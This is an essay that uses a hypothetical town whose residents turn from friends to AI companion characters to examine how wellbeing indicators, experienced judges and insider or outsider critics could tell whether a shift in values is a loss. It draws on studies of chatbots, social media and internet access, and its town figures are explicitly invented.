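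*Positive Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training AI systems. It calls alignment based purely on preferences "structurally inadequate", partly because social life and technology keep changing what people prefer. It also acknowledges that traditions disagree about what flourishing is, and that what helps a child flourish may not help an adult. A company that trained its systems to support flourishing would therefore avoid the instability of preferences but would still face disagreement about what flourishing is.

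*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), the companion paper that Ruan wrote with Teubner and Bremen, proposes to track flourishing in six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character, social relationships, and financial security. It calls for proxy indicators that assessors could follow in real time. These would be more practical than organising 400 dinners, but some of them could make the standard depend on contentment again. Happiness is one of the six domains, and if the indicator for relationships were people's satisfaction with them, Ines might score very well on it.

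### Whether the changed town would write the same list

The dinner test doesn't rely on anyone's approval, but the list of capabilities that makes dinners relevant needs a justification. Nussbaum argues for the list mainly from judgements about what a life worthy of human dignity requires, which she invites readers to test against their own. She gives a supporting role to what people want when they are informed, safe and free from intimidation, and to the prospect that people with different religions and philosophies could all accept the list as a basis for politics.

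Alison Jaggar argues in *Reasoning About Well-Being* (2006) that this method leaves too much authority with the philosopher who applies it, because the philosopher can count agreement as support and attribute disagreement to ignorance or adaptation. Khader has also called the method elitist. Drawing up the list democratically would answer this complaint but, as Robeyns points out, people brought up to expect little may leave out capabilities that they wrongly think are beyond them.

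If the town held an assembly in year 10 to draw up its own list, it would probably keep life, health and bodily integrity, since nothing about the characters makes people care less about those. It might well amend affiliation to include company of any kind, or it might keep the wording and understand it differently. Ratti and Graves note that technology can change what people take a capability to be, and give the example of social media changing how people think about relationships. If the year-10 assessors counted a character as someone to call on in a crisis, they could find that affiliation had improved.

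Whether this matters depends on what the agreement is for. If the assembly's vote is meant as evidence of what people need, it has the same weakness as the 340 approvals, because the characters helped to produce the vote. The older reading has a weakness too. When Nussbaum wrote her list, people had only each other to talk to, so nobody who agreed with it had compared human company with the characters' company.

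If the list is supposed to justify laws, the vote matters even if the voters are mistaken. Terlazzo says a government owes people two kinds of respect. It should let them live by their own convictions, and it should not officially treat those convictions as worthless. A town that left Ines alone but declared her way of life deficient would show her only the first kind. Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences has this fault, despite Nussbaum's later attempts to ground the list in terms that people with different views of the good life could share.

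The researcher can at least publish the results under both readings. Suppose 850 of the 1,000 townspeople could find human company at short notice in year 0, and 500 can in year 10. If characters count as company, all 1,000 can find it in year 10. Ines and a neighbour who misses the choir could agree that these figures are correct, but they would still disagree about whether the number of people who can find company had fallen by 350 or risen by 150. A capability measure doesn't depend on how content people are, but it does depend on a judgement about which opportunities matter, and the characters may have changed that judgement too.

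## Wellbeing data as a check on approval

Ines and her neighbour may never agree whether a character counts as company, but both would think it bad to die at fifty or to lie awake until four most nights. The researcher can count deaths and hours of sleep without asking anyone what they approve of, so she could use these figures to check the 340 approvals.

### How far values can move the reading

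A change of values can affect an indicator in two ways. It can change how people live. Someone who stops caring about sleep will go to bed later, and a device on her wrist will correctly record fewer hours. It can also change the reading while life stays the same, as when a man who has come to expect less of his health stops mentioning his cough. The second effect is the bigger problem because the researcher would be measuring the new values again. The table roughly ranks common measures, starting with those least susceptible to this second effect.

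| Measure | How new values could change the reading and nothing else |
|---|---|
| Deaths from all causes | Hardly at all |
| Sleep, recorded by a device | People who dislike monitoring may refuse to wear it |
| Illness, found by examining a random sample | Doctors may move the threshold for a diagnosis |
| Suicide | Families and coroners may call it an accident where people think it shameful |
| Tested skills | People may not try hard at something they no longer care about |
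| Time spent with others, from diaries | People may count an evening with a character as company |
| Illness, as people report it | People may revise their idea of good health |
| Life satisfaction | People may revise their idea of a good life |

Some of the sturdier measures are weak in a different way because they count rare events. At ten suicides a year per 100,000 people, a town of 1,000 would average one every ten years, so the rate could double without the researcher noticing. A questionnaire would give her 1,000 answers in a week, but she would have to know what the answers meant.

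### Bill's five out of ten

*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (McPhail and Haines, 2010) describes a made-up patient, Bill, who sees his doctor six months after a prostate operation. He rates his current health at 5 out of 10. He now thinks his health six months ago deserved a 9, and he believes he told the doctor 6 at the time, but the rating in his file is 3.

By the file, Bill is two points better, and by his own account he is four points worse. Two things separate these figures. One is recall bias, the recall error described earlier, since he said 3 and remembers 6. The other is response shift, which happens when people change what a point on the scale means. Bill explains that he hadn't known how bad symptoms could get, so a condition he thinks he called a 6 now looks like a 9. The three parts add up to the change on file:

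change on file = change as he sees it now + response shift + recall bias

2 = (5 − 9) + (9 − 6) + (6 − 3)

McPhail and Haines correct the change Bill perceives by adding back his recall bias. The result is −1, so by their method he is slightly worse.

They then tried the method on 101 older patients in a Brisbane hospital, who rated their health on arrival and again when they left, typically after about five weeks. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating rose by 9.3 points, but the patients perceived an improvement of 26.7. Recall bias accounted for 15.7 points of the difference and response shift for only 1.7. On a second measure, the gap between rated and perceived improvement was large enough to matter clinically for 84 patients, and correcting for recall bias reduced that number to eight.

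This helps a researcher who has kept the year-0 answers, because a record removes recall bias. But the method relies on patients distinguishing between two similar questions, how they would now rate their health on arrival and how they rated it at the time. A patient who gave the same answer to both would show no response shift, and the average answers were only about two points apart. Ten years with the characters could also shift people's standards far more than five weeks in hospital, so a woman who rates her social life at 8 in both years may have come to expect less company.

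People misremember their happiness as well as their health. Prati and Senik, in *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, used four long-running surveys from the United States, France, Britain and Germany, in which more than 60,000 adults had rated their current and past life satisfaction. On average, people understated how happy they had been and so overstated their improvement. Happy people overstated how much their lives had improved, while unhappy people exaggerated the decline. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?*, Prati and Senik describe "a certain confusion between feeling happy and feeling better". If the 340 are content, many of them will probably remember life before the characters as worse than it seemed then, and the 60 may remember it as better.

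### Kerala, Bihar and the United States

The same difficulty arises when officials compare places. In a short editorial, *Health*, Sen (2002) contrasts patients' views of their own health with doctors' views from outside, and warns that relying on patients' views can be extremely misleading. His evidence included the contrast between Kerala and Bihar mentioned earlier, which more recent figures still show.

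| | Reported an illness in the past 15 days | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Bihar | 9.9% | 69.1 years |
| Kerala | 39.7% | 75.3 years |

The illness figures come from the national health survey described in Down To Earth's *Rapidly greying Kerala and Bengal have the highest number of sick people*, and the life expectancies come from CEDA, a data centre at Ashoka University. Sen added that Americans report even more of the same illnesses than Keralans do, although they live longer, to about 79 in 2018. Judged by reported illness alone, Bihar would be healthier than both Kerala and the United States.

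Sen thinks schooling and medical care make Keralans better at recognising illness, but Down To Earth also points to the state's large share of old people, who are ill more often. Sen had already noted that the gap appeared within age groups too.

Researchers disagree about whether the explanation works for individuals. If disadvantaged people failed to notice illness, they should report less of it than better-off people in the same country. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, found the opposite in a 2014 survey. They also cite earlier work in which people with no education were 2.5 times as likely to report a recent illness as those who had studied beyond school. Yet *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* says wealthier Indians tend to report more illness. Poor people could also be so much sicker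 that they report more illness even though they fail to notice much of it.

Tests on the same people avoid some of this. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports with diagnostic tests and found that the reports substantially understated high blood pressure and lung disease. Self-reports are still useful, since the paper also notes that people's ratings of their overall health predict mortality reasonably well. They are most likely to mislead when the groups being compared have different ideas of what is normal, and the town in year 0 and the town in year 10 may be two such groups.

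### Trials of chatbots

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the largest trial relevant to the town, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The table gives regression coefficients for some of the results. The last row shows the change associated with more daily use, and the other rows compare groups.

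| Comparison | Random? | Loneliness (1 to 4) | Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Neutral voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Personal topics, compared with a free choice | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 |

The differences between groups are tiny. They also don't come from random assignment alone, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the expressive voice increased (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text).

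People who talked to the chatbot for longer also saw less of other people. This finding matters most for the town, but it is a correlation, because people chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues controlled for how lonely everyone was at the start, but if a man's wife left him in the second week, that might both make him lonelier and lead him to talk to the chatbot more.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the four weeks and socialised slightly less. A critic of the characters would fear this combination, because people would be feeling better about having less company. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The average participant also talked to the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day, far less than Ines's three hours.

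A newer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), has the missing comparison. Researchers randomly assigned people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games, so a holiday would affect both groups alike. Over three weeks, the chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. The researchers also expected lonelier people to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it that way to feel more effect on their relationships. They couldn't assign loneliness at random, so any such pattern would be a correlation, even in a randomised trial.

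A null result after three weeks is mildly reassuring about the first month, but it is weak evidence about wellbeing after ten years, because some harms, such as losing friends, can take years to develop.

### Social media and the young

Social media has a longer record, and most of *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) is about it. Under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand now rate their lives almost a point lower out of 10 than they did a decade ago, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre, which publishes the report. Over a longer period, young people became happier in 85 of 136 countries.

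Much of the evidence on the causes is correlational. In a 2022 survey of more than 270,000 pupils in 47 countries, girls in Western Europe who used social media for over seven hours a day rated their lives almost a point lower than girls who used it for less than one hour. Among boys outside Western Europe there was essentially no gap. Unhappiness may itself lead girls to spend more time on social media. Pupils who used social media lightly were also more satisfied than those who didn't use it at all, and the heaviest users were more likely than light users to be either perfectly satisfied or very dissatisfied.

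One chapter comes closer to establishing cause and effect. It covers 30 European countries between 2016 and 2024 and uses local connection speeds to isolate the part of people's internet use that didn't depend on their mood. Loneliness may lead a teenager to go online more, but it doesn't change the local connection speed. Estimated this way, internet use had a strongly negative effect on the wellbeing of the youngest adults and a slightly positive one on baby boomers, while standard estimates showed no significant harm overall. The method assumes that connection speed affects wellbeing only through internet use, which is doubtful because a fast connection may also change where people work and whether local shops survive.

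The contributors disagree about how much harm social media has done. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch argue that it has done enough to account for a substantial part of the rise in mental illness among Western adolescents. Another chapter finds that three prominent reports on the subject shared less than 1 per cent of their sources. The editors call heavy use an important part of the explanation in some countries, but young people elsewhere use social media about as much and have mostly become happier.

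### Survival as the standard

The economist Robin Hanson judges cultures by whether they help their members survive and reproduce, a standard that doesn't depend on survey answers. *Our Big Oops* argues that humanity used to have hundreds of thousands of separate peasant cultures, and that war, famine and disease eliminated the ruinous ones. This process is much like the guardrail that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but Hanson thinks it began to fail well over a century ago. In his view, there is now something close to a single elite world culture, cultures hardly ever die, and activists push for changes that have little to do with survival. He worries less about firms and technologies, which still compete, than about norms that individuals can't easily change alone. His main example is falling fertility.

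Hanson expects small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years, to dominate the world within a few centuries. At that rate, a group would double fifteen times in 300 years, to about 33,000 times its original size.

To readers who may not care whether their behaviour is adaptive, Hanson replies that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs to have some. This argument treats survival as a means to other things. A people who lived for music and survived by giving it up would have failed by their own standard. Slavery persisted for thousands of years without becoming any better. Hanson seems to accept that other things matter too, since he says that reviving poverty, war and disease might restore the old pressures, but at obviously severe costs. He can't be measuring those costs only by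 whether people leave descendants.

A critic writing for Mises Wire objects more broadly that Hanson treats human beings as merely physical material, but one can reject Hanson's standard without settling that question. People can also notice a harmful custom and drop it without their whole culture dying first, although this is harder if the custom has changed what they regard as harmful.

For the town, birth rates have another drawback, because they depend directly on what people want. If couples who spend their evenings with characters have fewer children, the count will be accurate but may only reflect the change in values. Survival works better as a minimum standard, since a town with no children and no newcomers will die out whatever its last residents think of it.

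### Good figures and a missing loss

Someone has to choose the indicators of wellbeing, and that choice can determine whether a population appears better or worse off. In the *World Happiness Report*, 79 countries showed significant gains in how people rated their lives between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, and 41 showed losses, but negative emotions became more common in every region of the world. Similarly, a monastery that wakes its monks at two in the morning to pray would score badly on sleep, though the monks wouldn't consider that a loss.

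Even if everyone agreed on a list of wellbeing indicators, all of them could improve while people lost something that wasn't on the list. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. People in the tank could be very satisfied with their lives. He thought most of us would still refuse to plug in, because we want to actually write a novel or make a friend, not just have the experience of doing so.

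The philosopher Felipe De Brigard later asked people to suppose that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Many said they would stay. So some of the reluctance to plug in may be attachment to the life one already has. The same attachment makes the judgements of the characters in both year 0 and year 10 less reliable.

A good list would reveal the loss in Nozick's machine anyway, because nobody in the tank spends time with other people. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is a harder case. Its citizens are healthy, cheerful and almost never alone. They have given up lasting love, family life and serious art, and conditioning from infancy has taught them not to miss any of it. They die at about sixty, but the example would work just as well if they lived to ninety. An assessor would find the loss only if she measured lasting attachments, which she would do only if she already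 valued them.

Wellbeing indicators are better at refuting claims than at proving that all is well. If a firm says its product helps people sleep, and they sleep less because of it, the firm's claim is false whatever its users think of the product. To show that nobody has lost anything, a researcher would need a complete list of what matters, which nobody has. The firm can always claim some other benefit, but it then has to name that benefit, and the researcher may be able to check it too.

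### Sleep and company in the town

Suppose the researcher gave all 1,000 people wristbands that record sleep and asked them to keep diaries of the time they spent in a room with another human being. She chose that wording so that nobody would count time with a character.

| | Hours of sleep a night, year 0 → year 10 | Hours of company a week, year 0 → year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The 400 who switched | 6.6 → 7.4 | 15 → 4 |
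| The 300 who put friendship first in both years | 6.6 → 6.7 | 18 → 12 |
| The 300 who never put it first | 6.6 → 7.1 | 12 → 6 |
| Everyone | 6.6 → 7.1 | 15 → 7 |

These figures count against any critic who said the characters would keep everyone up all night, and against the firm if it advertised the characters as practice for making real friends. Either could reply that the figures would have been worse without the characters, so the researcher needs to estimate how sleep and time with other people would have changed anyway.

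The switchers gained 48 minutes of sleep a night and lost 11 hours of company a week. To call this an overall gain or loss, she would have to decide how much an hour of each is worth, and Ines would value the company at close to nothing.

The second row is easier to judge. Those 300 people lost six hours with other people, a third of the total, and gained six minutes of sleep. A change in their values can't explain the loss, because they ranked friendship first in both years. If the estimate shows that they would otherwise have kept most of those six hours, the characters deprived them of something they valued before the change and still value now. The 340 approvals don't offset this loss, because they came from other people.

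## Asking people who have lived both ways

The researcher can't weigh the switchers' extra sleep against their lost company without knowing what an hour with friends is worth compared with an hour with a character. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill proposes settling such comparisons by asking people who have experienced both. He argues that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all of these people decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. He applies the test to whole ways of life too, and if the judges disagree, the majority's verdict is final. Mill discounts a contented fool's disagreement with Socrates about whose life is better, because the fool knows only his own side of the question.

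Someone who has lived both ways judges the new life partly from inside and partly from outside. She rates both lives on one scale, her own, which avoids the problem of adding up ratings from two versions of Ines. But if one of the lives was a transformative experience, it may have given her the values she uses to compare them.

### Who counts as a judge

At face value, the test favours the characters. The 400 switchers all put friendship first before they took up the characters, and 340 of them approve of the change.

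Mill would also require these judges to be equally capable of enjoying both lives. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" that can die from mere lack of nourishment. People then settle for lesser pleasures because they can't get the others or can no longer enjoy them. In the dinner test, 240 of the 400 switchers were still good at keeping company. Since only 60 switchers regret the change, at least 180 of those 240 must approve of it. So even if the researcher disqualified everyone who had lost the skill, at least three-quarters of the remaining judges would approve of the switch.

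Being good at keeping company isn't the same as enjoying it, so a critic could disqualify more of the judges, and it is hard to know where to stop. Mill himself doubts that anyone who remained equally open to both kinds of pleasure ever calmly preferred the lower. But if preferring a character proves that a woman has lost her feeling for friendship, the remaining judges can only favour friendship. A fan of the characters could likewise claim that people who go back to their friends never learned to enjoy a character properly. The researcher therefore has to test people's capacities separately, before she hears their verdicts.

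She also shouldn't infer the verdict from what people do. Mill points out that people often choose the nearer good knowing it is worth less, as when they ruin their health for a pleasure. Ines's three hours an evening don't show which life she would choose if she considered it calmly.

The order in which people lived the two lives may also matter. Suppose 100 people spend a year on each, and the researcher randomly picks 50 to start with friends.

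| Order | Prefer characters afterwards |
|---|---|
| Friends, then characters | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Characters, then friends | 15 of 50 (30%) |

If the more recent life gets the same advantage in either order, she can estimate the preference without that advantage by averaging the two shares, which gives 55 per cent. The advantage is half the difference between the shares, or 25 points. Everyone in the town who switched belongs in the first row, and someone who saw only that row would conclude that a large majority preferred the characters, when opinion was almost evenly split.

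People who choose to give up their character, or to return to it, are unlikely to be typical. Those who give it up may have got the least out of it, and those who return may have coped worst without it. An experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing at random who tries the other life.

### Beijing students and the open internet

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, did this with students at two universities in Beijing. The Chinese government blocks many foreign websites, including those of the BBC and the *New York Times*. Of the 1,807 students who joined the study in late 2015, 331 already used software to get around the blocks. These students came from richer and better-connected families than the rest, so asking only them would have meant asking an unusual group. Chen and Yang randomly assigned the other 1,476 to four groups.

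| | No encouragement | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|
| No free access | 185 students | 328 students |
| Free access for 18 months | 313 students | 650 students |

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters about foreign news sites. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 on each of four quizzes by finding answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition.

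Access alone changed little. Only 55 per cent of the students who got access without encouragement activated the software, although setup took less than a minute. By comparison, 86 per cent of the students who won a video-streaming subscription activated it within a week. Even students who regularly used the software spent almost no time on foreign news.

The newsletters didn't get students reading either, but the quizzes did. While the quizzes ran, encouraged students who had activated the software read the *New York Times* for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and the increase largely persisted after the payments stopped. That is not much, but even paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes on its website. When the free access ended, more than a year after the last quiz, 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to renew it. In an American Economic Association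 article about the study, Yang says, "We need to tell people where to look," but his results suggest that some people also need to be paid to do it.

The students who read foreign news also came to value it more. They trusted foreign outlets more and thought they would learn more from them, while the control group's opinion stayed low. The readers also trusted China's central government less, by 1.58 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and were more likely to think it important to live in a democracy. The last of these is close to a change in values. Students who received the encouragement without access hardly differed from those who received neither, so the encouragement alone doesn't explain the changes.

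Before the quizzes, many of the students had little interest in foreign news partly because they had never read it, so their behaviour suggested that they weren't missing anything. Ines's lack of interest in dinner with friends might be similar. If the town reopened its choir and nobody came, the Beijing experiment would give officials reason to pay people to attend for a few months before concluding that nobody wanted one.

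Chen and Yang think students had underestimated the value of foreign news, but they can't rule out other explanations, such as students forming a habit or being too impressed by what they found. Some of the students' beliefs also became less accurate. Their forecasts of US economic growth moved further from the true figure, and they were slightly too pessimistic about the Shanghai stock market. The students were now reading a mixture of two selections of news instead of one, and the new source influenced them too.

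### Paying people to leave Facebook

Unlike the experiment that gave the Beijing students something new, other experiments take away something people already use. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They reported greater wellbeing and spent more time socialising with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than people who had stayed on it, and valued it less.

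Facebook might have cited the higher valuation as proof of its benefits, which the researchers warn standard measures may exaggerate. But the lower valuation isn't necessarily right. People may have discovered that they could do without Facebook, or they may just have got out of the habit. The Facebook users came to place less value on what they had given up, just as the Beijing students came to value what they had gained. Both groups may have learned something, but both results also fit the explanation that people value what they are used to.

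*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger experiments, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27 per cent of each group $150 to stay off the app for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone would feel part of the same kind of study.

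| Effect of staying off the app | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in mood (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Less time on that app | 37 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day |
| Less time on all phone apps | 9 minutes a day | No detectable change |

The mood score combined how often people had felt happy, depressed and anxious. On average, the effects were equivalent to about 4 per cent of people going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The paper reports on mood, so it doesn't show whether people valued the apps less afterwards.

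People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it there. Participants in the 2020 study reported a larger shift to time offline, but nobody measured their phone use. The town may therefore have a problem, because taking away Ines's character might lead her to watch more television instead of spending evenings with friends as she used to.

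The people most attached to the apps did not get to judge, because the experiments included only those willing to leave for $25 a week, and fewer than 1 per cent of the users invited completed them. Those who left also did so while everyone else stayed, which makes leaving harder, as the TikTok experiment showed. Random assignment was still useful, because when Allcott and colleagues analysed their data with standard non-experimental methods, such as comparing heavy and light users, the results were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

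Six weeks away from Facebook doesn't restore anyone's earlier values. A woman who joined at fifteen and leaves at thirty doesn't become the woman she would have been if she had never joined. She also knows she can go back in November, so she has little reason to reorganize her life to do without it.

### Sending the townspeople both ways

The researcher could use these methods to create judges in the town. She should introduce the influence to some people and remove it from others, because removing an influence may not reverse its effects, as with the algorithm on X.

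1. She records which life people prefer and tests how well they can keep company.
2. She randomly divides the town's streets into three groups. On the "back" streets, she asks the switchers to give up their characters for a year. On the "forward" streets, she asks people who put friendship first in both years to spend most evenings with a character. On the remaining streets, nobody changes.
3. She pays the people going back to attend dinners or a choir for the first four months. Assigning whole streets means that they have neighbours to go with.
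4. At the end of the year, she asks people on all the streets which life they would choose for the next ten years, and why.
5. She then leaves everyone to live as they like, and a year later asks again and checks how they spend their evenings.

A researcher who assigns people to different ways of life needs everyone's consent, and the people most attached to their present life are the most likely to refuse. She should count people in the group she assigned them to, even if they refuse or give up after a month. Otherwise she would leave out those who hated the other life most and make it look better than it was.

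The figures below are invented. They show the percentage of people in each group who changed their preference, minus any change on the streets left alone.

| Sent back, now prefer friends | Sent forward, now prefer characters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | Both groups mostly prefer friends |
| 10% | 70% | Both groups mostly prefer characters |
| 70% | 70% | Most people prefer the life they had last |
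| 10% | 10% | Most people prefer the life they had before the trial |

If both groups prefer friends, the 340 approvals look like weak evidence, because most switchers changed their minds once they had company again, and people who tried a character for the first time still preferred friends. Before calling the change a loss, the researcher should check that she hasn't favoured friends in the comparison. A paid choir and organised dinners may provide better company than the town can sustain, and a year may be too short to grow fond of a character.

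If both groups prefer characters, the approvals look like much stronger evidence, because people who had always put friendship first would have changed their minds without starting out attached to a character. But the firm tuned its characters to keep users talking, so people might be choosing Mill's nearer good. The researcher could repeat the trial with untuned characters. She should also look separately at the people sent back who were still good at keeping company. If they prefer characters too, a lost skill can't explain their preference.

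If people mostly prefer whichever life they had last, their approval depends on exposure. The two versions of Ines, who each gave her own life an 8, would fit this pattern. The 340 approvals would then provide almost no evidence about which life is better, and neither would the disapproval people might have expressed in year 0. But the town would have learned that a preference for characters is fairly easy to reverse, so letting people try them is less risky. The follow-up a year later would show whether the new preferences last when nobody is paying or asking people to live in a particular way.

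The result is hardest to interpret if few people change their minds. Perhaps some people are suited to characters and others to friends, in which case the town should keep both available. Or one year may be too short to overcome the switchers' ten years of habit and the others' lifetime of friendship. If people's answers are still shifting in the twelfth month, the researcher should extend the trial.

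Even a long trial wouldn't make the two groups equally experienced. The switchers have lived both ways for years, while the people sent forward have had only a year with a character. Nobody in either group grew up with the characters. For someone who did, evenings with friends would be the unfamiliar way to live, and she might need to learn how to spend time with friends before she could say whether she liked it.

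## Outside cultures and less-exposed communities as judges

All the judges so far have lived in the town, including those the researcher sent back to their friends or forward to a character. Outsiders have no character to be loyal to and no way of life there to defend, but they know less about the town and bring their own values.

### Infanticide in Athens

The classic argument for looking outside comes from Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith thought people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator, an onlooker with nothing at stake, would see it. He also described how badly custom can distort a society's moral judgment.

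In almost every ancient Greek state, including Athens, parents could abandon a newborn baby to hunger or wild animals if raising it was inconvenient, and nobody blamed them. Smith thinks the practice probably began among poor people who often couldn't feed both themselves and a child, which he considers an excuse. The Athenians continued long after they had lost that excuse because they were too used to the practice to see how terrible it was. Smith notes that Aristotle wanted magistrates to encourage it in many cases, and that Plato never condemned it. So a society's customs can be harmful even if its best thinkers have considered and approved them.

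In *Adam Smith and the contemporary world* (2010), Sen takes up Smith's idea and argues that impartiality has to go beyond the concerns of a local group. He calls impartiality "closed" if people are fair only among themselves and "open" if they also listen to outsiders. He counts the philosopher John Rawls's theory as closed because it asks which principles the members of one society would choose if they didn't know their own place in it. *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) defends Rawls, arguing that his theory has plenty of room for open impartiality. Whoever is right about Rawls, the townspeople could be perfectly fair to one another in year 10 without ever hearing a serious objection to the characters.

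Imagining an outsider may not help people much in judging their own drift. David Golemboski argues in *The impartiality of Smith's spectator* (2018) that the imagined spectator is a product of people's upbringing and tends to repeat conventional morality. When Ines imagines an onlooker, she probably imagines someone like the people she knows at home. Richardson (2021), in *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, replies that dealing with outsiders also shapes people's consciences, and so lets them correct local prejudices. But this requires real outsiders who don't share those prejudices, and most of the Athenians' neighbours would have told them that abandoning babies was fine.

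### Judges with customs of their own

Smith also knew how badly outsiders can judge. Europeans of his time were appalled that some North American peoples squeezed their babies' heads between boards until they were almost square, and some missionaries blamed the practice for what they took to be those peoples' stupidity. But Smith points out that European women had spent most of a century squeezing their own bodies into a similar shape, although people knew it caused deformities and disease.

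Smith didn't always follow his own warning. In the same part of the book, he describes the "savage nations" of Asia, Africa and America as habitual deceivers, based on accounts from people who had dealt with them. Colonial officials who held such opinions had the power to act on them.

Englund (2016), in *Human rights*, recounts that in 1947, when the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the anthropologist Melville Herskovits asked how it could apply to all human beings without just stating the values of Western Europe and America. He noted that some of the men behind earlier declarations of liberty had owned slaves, and that colonised peoples had little reason to believe those who professed a love of freedom while denying it to them. The American Anthropological Association published his statement without a vote of its members, and people later took it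 for the association's position.

Englund doubts that the statement is relativist, although many people have read it as saying that no culture can judge another. Englund points to Herskovits's complaint that colonial rulers had used the differences between cultures to govern people and had overlooked what the cultures had in common. On this reading, Herskovits objected mainly to judges who had conquered the people they were judging. The town could meet that objection by inviting outside judges who have no power over it.

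In 1999 the association's members voted for a very different text, the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*. The association took the Universal Declaration as a starting point and accepted a duty to "protest and oppose" when a society denies people the chance to develop their capacity for culture. It kept this commitment in its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, but called earlier attempts to write down human rights culture-bound and said that people have to keep negotiating what those rights mean. Anthropologists as a whole are less settled, and *Cultural Relativism 2.0* describes relativism as "neither fully endorsed nor completely repudiated".

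Refusing all outside judgement can also harm people. Nagengast's *Women, Individual Rights and Cultural Relativity* describes how despotic states and patriarchs have used a simplified relativism to excuse abuses against women. The firm behind the characters could similarly tell critics from other towns that they don't understand the local culture.

Critics from other towns might misunderstand it. Khader, who defines adaptive preferences by their effect on basic flourishing, warns development workers about three errors. The first is to mistake a practical obstacle for a state of mind. If a widower stays in because the last bus leaves at six, an outsider may try to talk him into wanting company when he needs a later bus. The second is to misread a trade-off. A woman who nurses her mother every evening might talk to a character because she can't fit in anything else, and still care more about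 her friends. The third is to mistake difference for deprivation. Visitors from a place where nobody lives alone might pity Martin, even if he has always liked an empty house.

*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020), which broadly supports Khader, argues that practitioners should also distinguish between the states they now call adaptive preferences, because this affects how they should intervene. The widower and the nurse both spend their evenings with a character, but a lecture on friendship wouldn't help either of them.

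### Critics from inside

Michael Walzer would prefer a critic who belongs to the society being judged. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, one of the Tanner Lectures, he compares the detached critic to an imperial judge in a backward colony, who applies universal principles and has no other interest in the place. He grants that such a critic may be useful, but he thinks most social critics, including Gandhi and Orwell, have argued with fellow members of their own society and appealed to principles those members already held.

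This works because societies profess ideals they don't live up to. Walzer's example is equality. The French revolutionaries mostly meant equality before the law and careers open to talent, but the word implied more than that, and later critics held the middle classes to the broader meaning. In the town, a critic might ask why people who still call themselves good neighbours let an old man go all winter without a visit. Ines might listen to that, but she would probably resent a stranger telling her that her evenings are worthless.

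But the critic has also spent ten years in the town. Walzer wants critics to stand only a little to one side of society, so whatever changes the society may well change them too. The meanings of the words they share may also have changed. If people come to think that a good neighbour is someone who recommends a character to a lonely old man, the town already lives up to its ideal. Walzer says critics offer their interpretations of a shared morality for the approval of the people who share it. He adds that critics can always reopen the argument, because people can change their minds and the population itself changes. But each new generation in the town may be less receptive to the case for friends than the last.

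Insiders and outsiders can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. An outsider is more likely to notice that "neighbour" has changed meaning, while one of the 300 people who put friendship first throughout is more likely to know why the change matters to the town and how to point it out without giving offence.

### The Marubo and the Amish

The Marubo, an Indigenous people of about 2,000 in the Brazilian Amazon, show some of the difficulties of relying on communities that have had little to do with AI systems, which might seem to be the best judges. They received fast satellite internet from Starlink in September 2023. IBTimes UK's *Elders Of Amazon Tribe Slam Elon Musk's Starlink* quotes what Tsainama Marubo, who was 73, told the *New York Times* some months later, "When it arrived, everyone was happy. But now, things have gotten worse." According to the *Times*, she also asked that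 nobody take the internet away. Other Marubo valued being able to call for help after snake bites and keep in touch with distant relatives, as the blog post *What Happens When a Remote Amazon Tribe Gets Access to the Internet?* recounts, while elders complained that people had become lazy.

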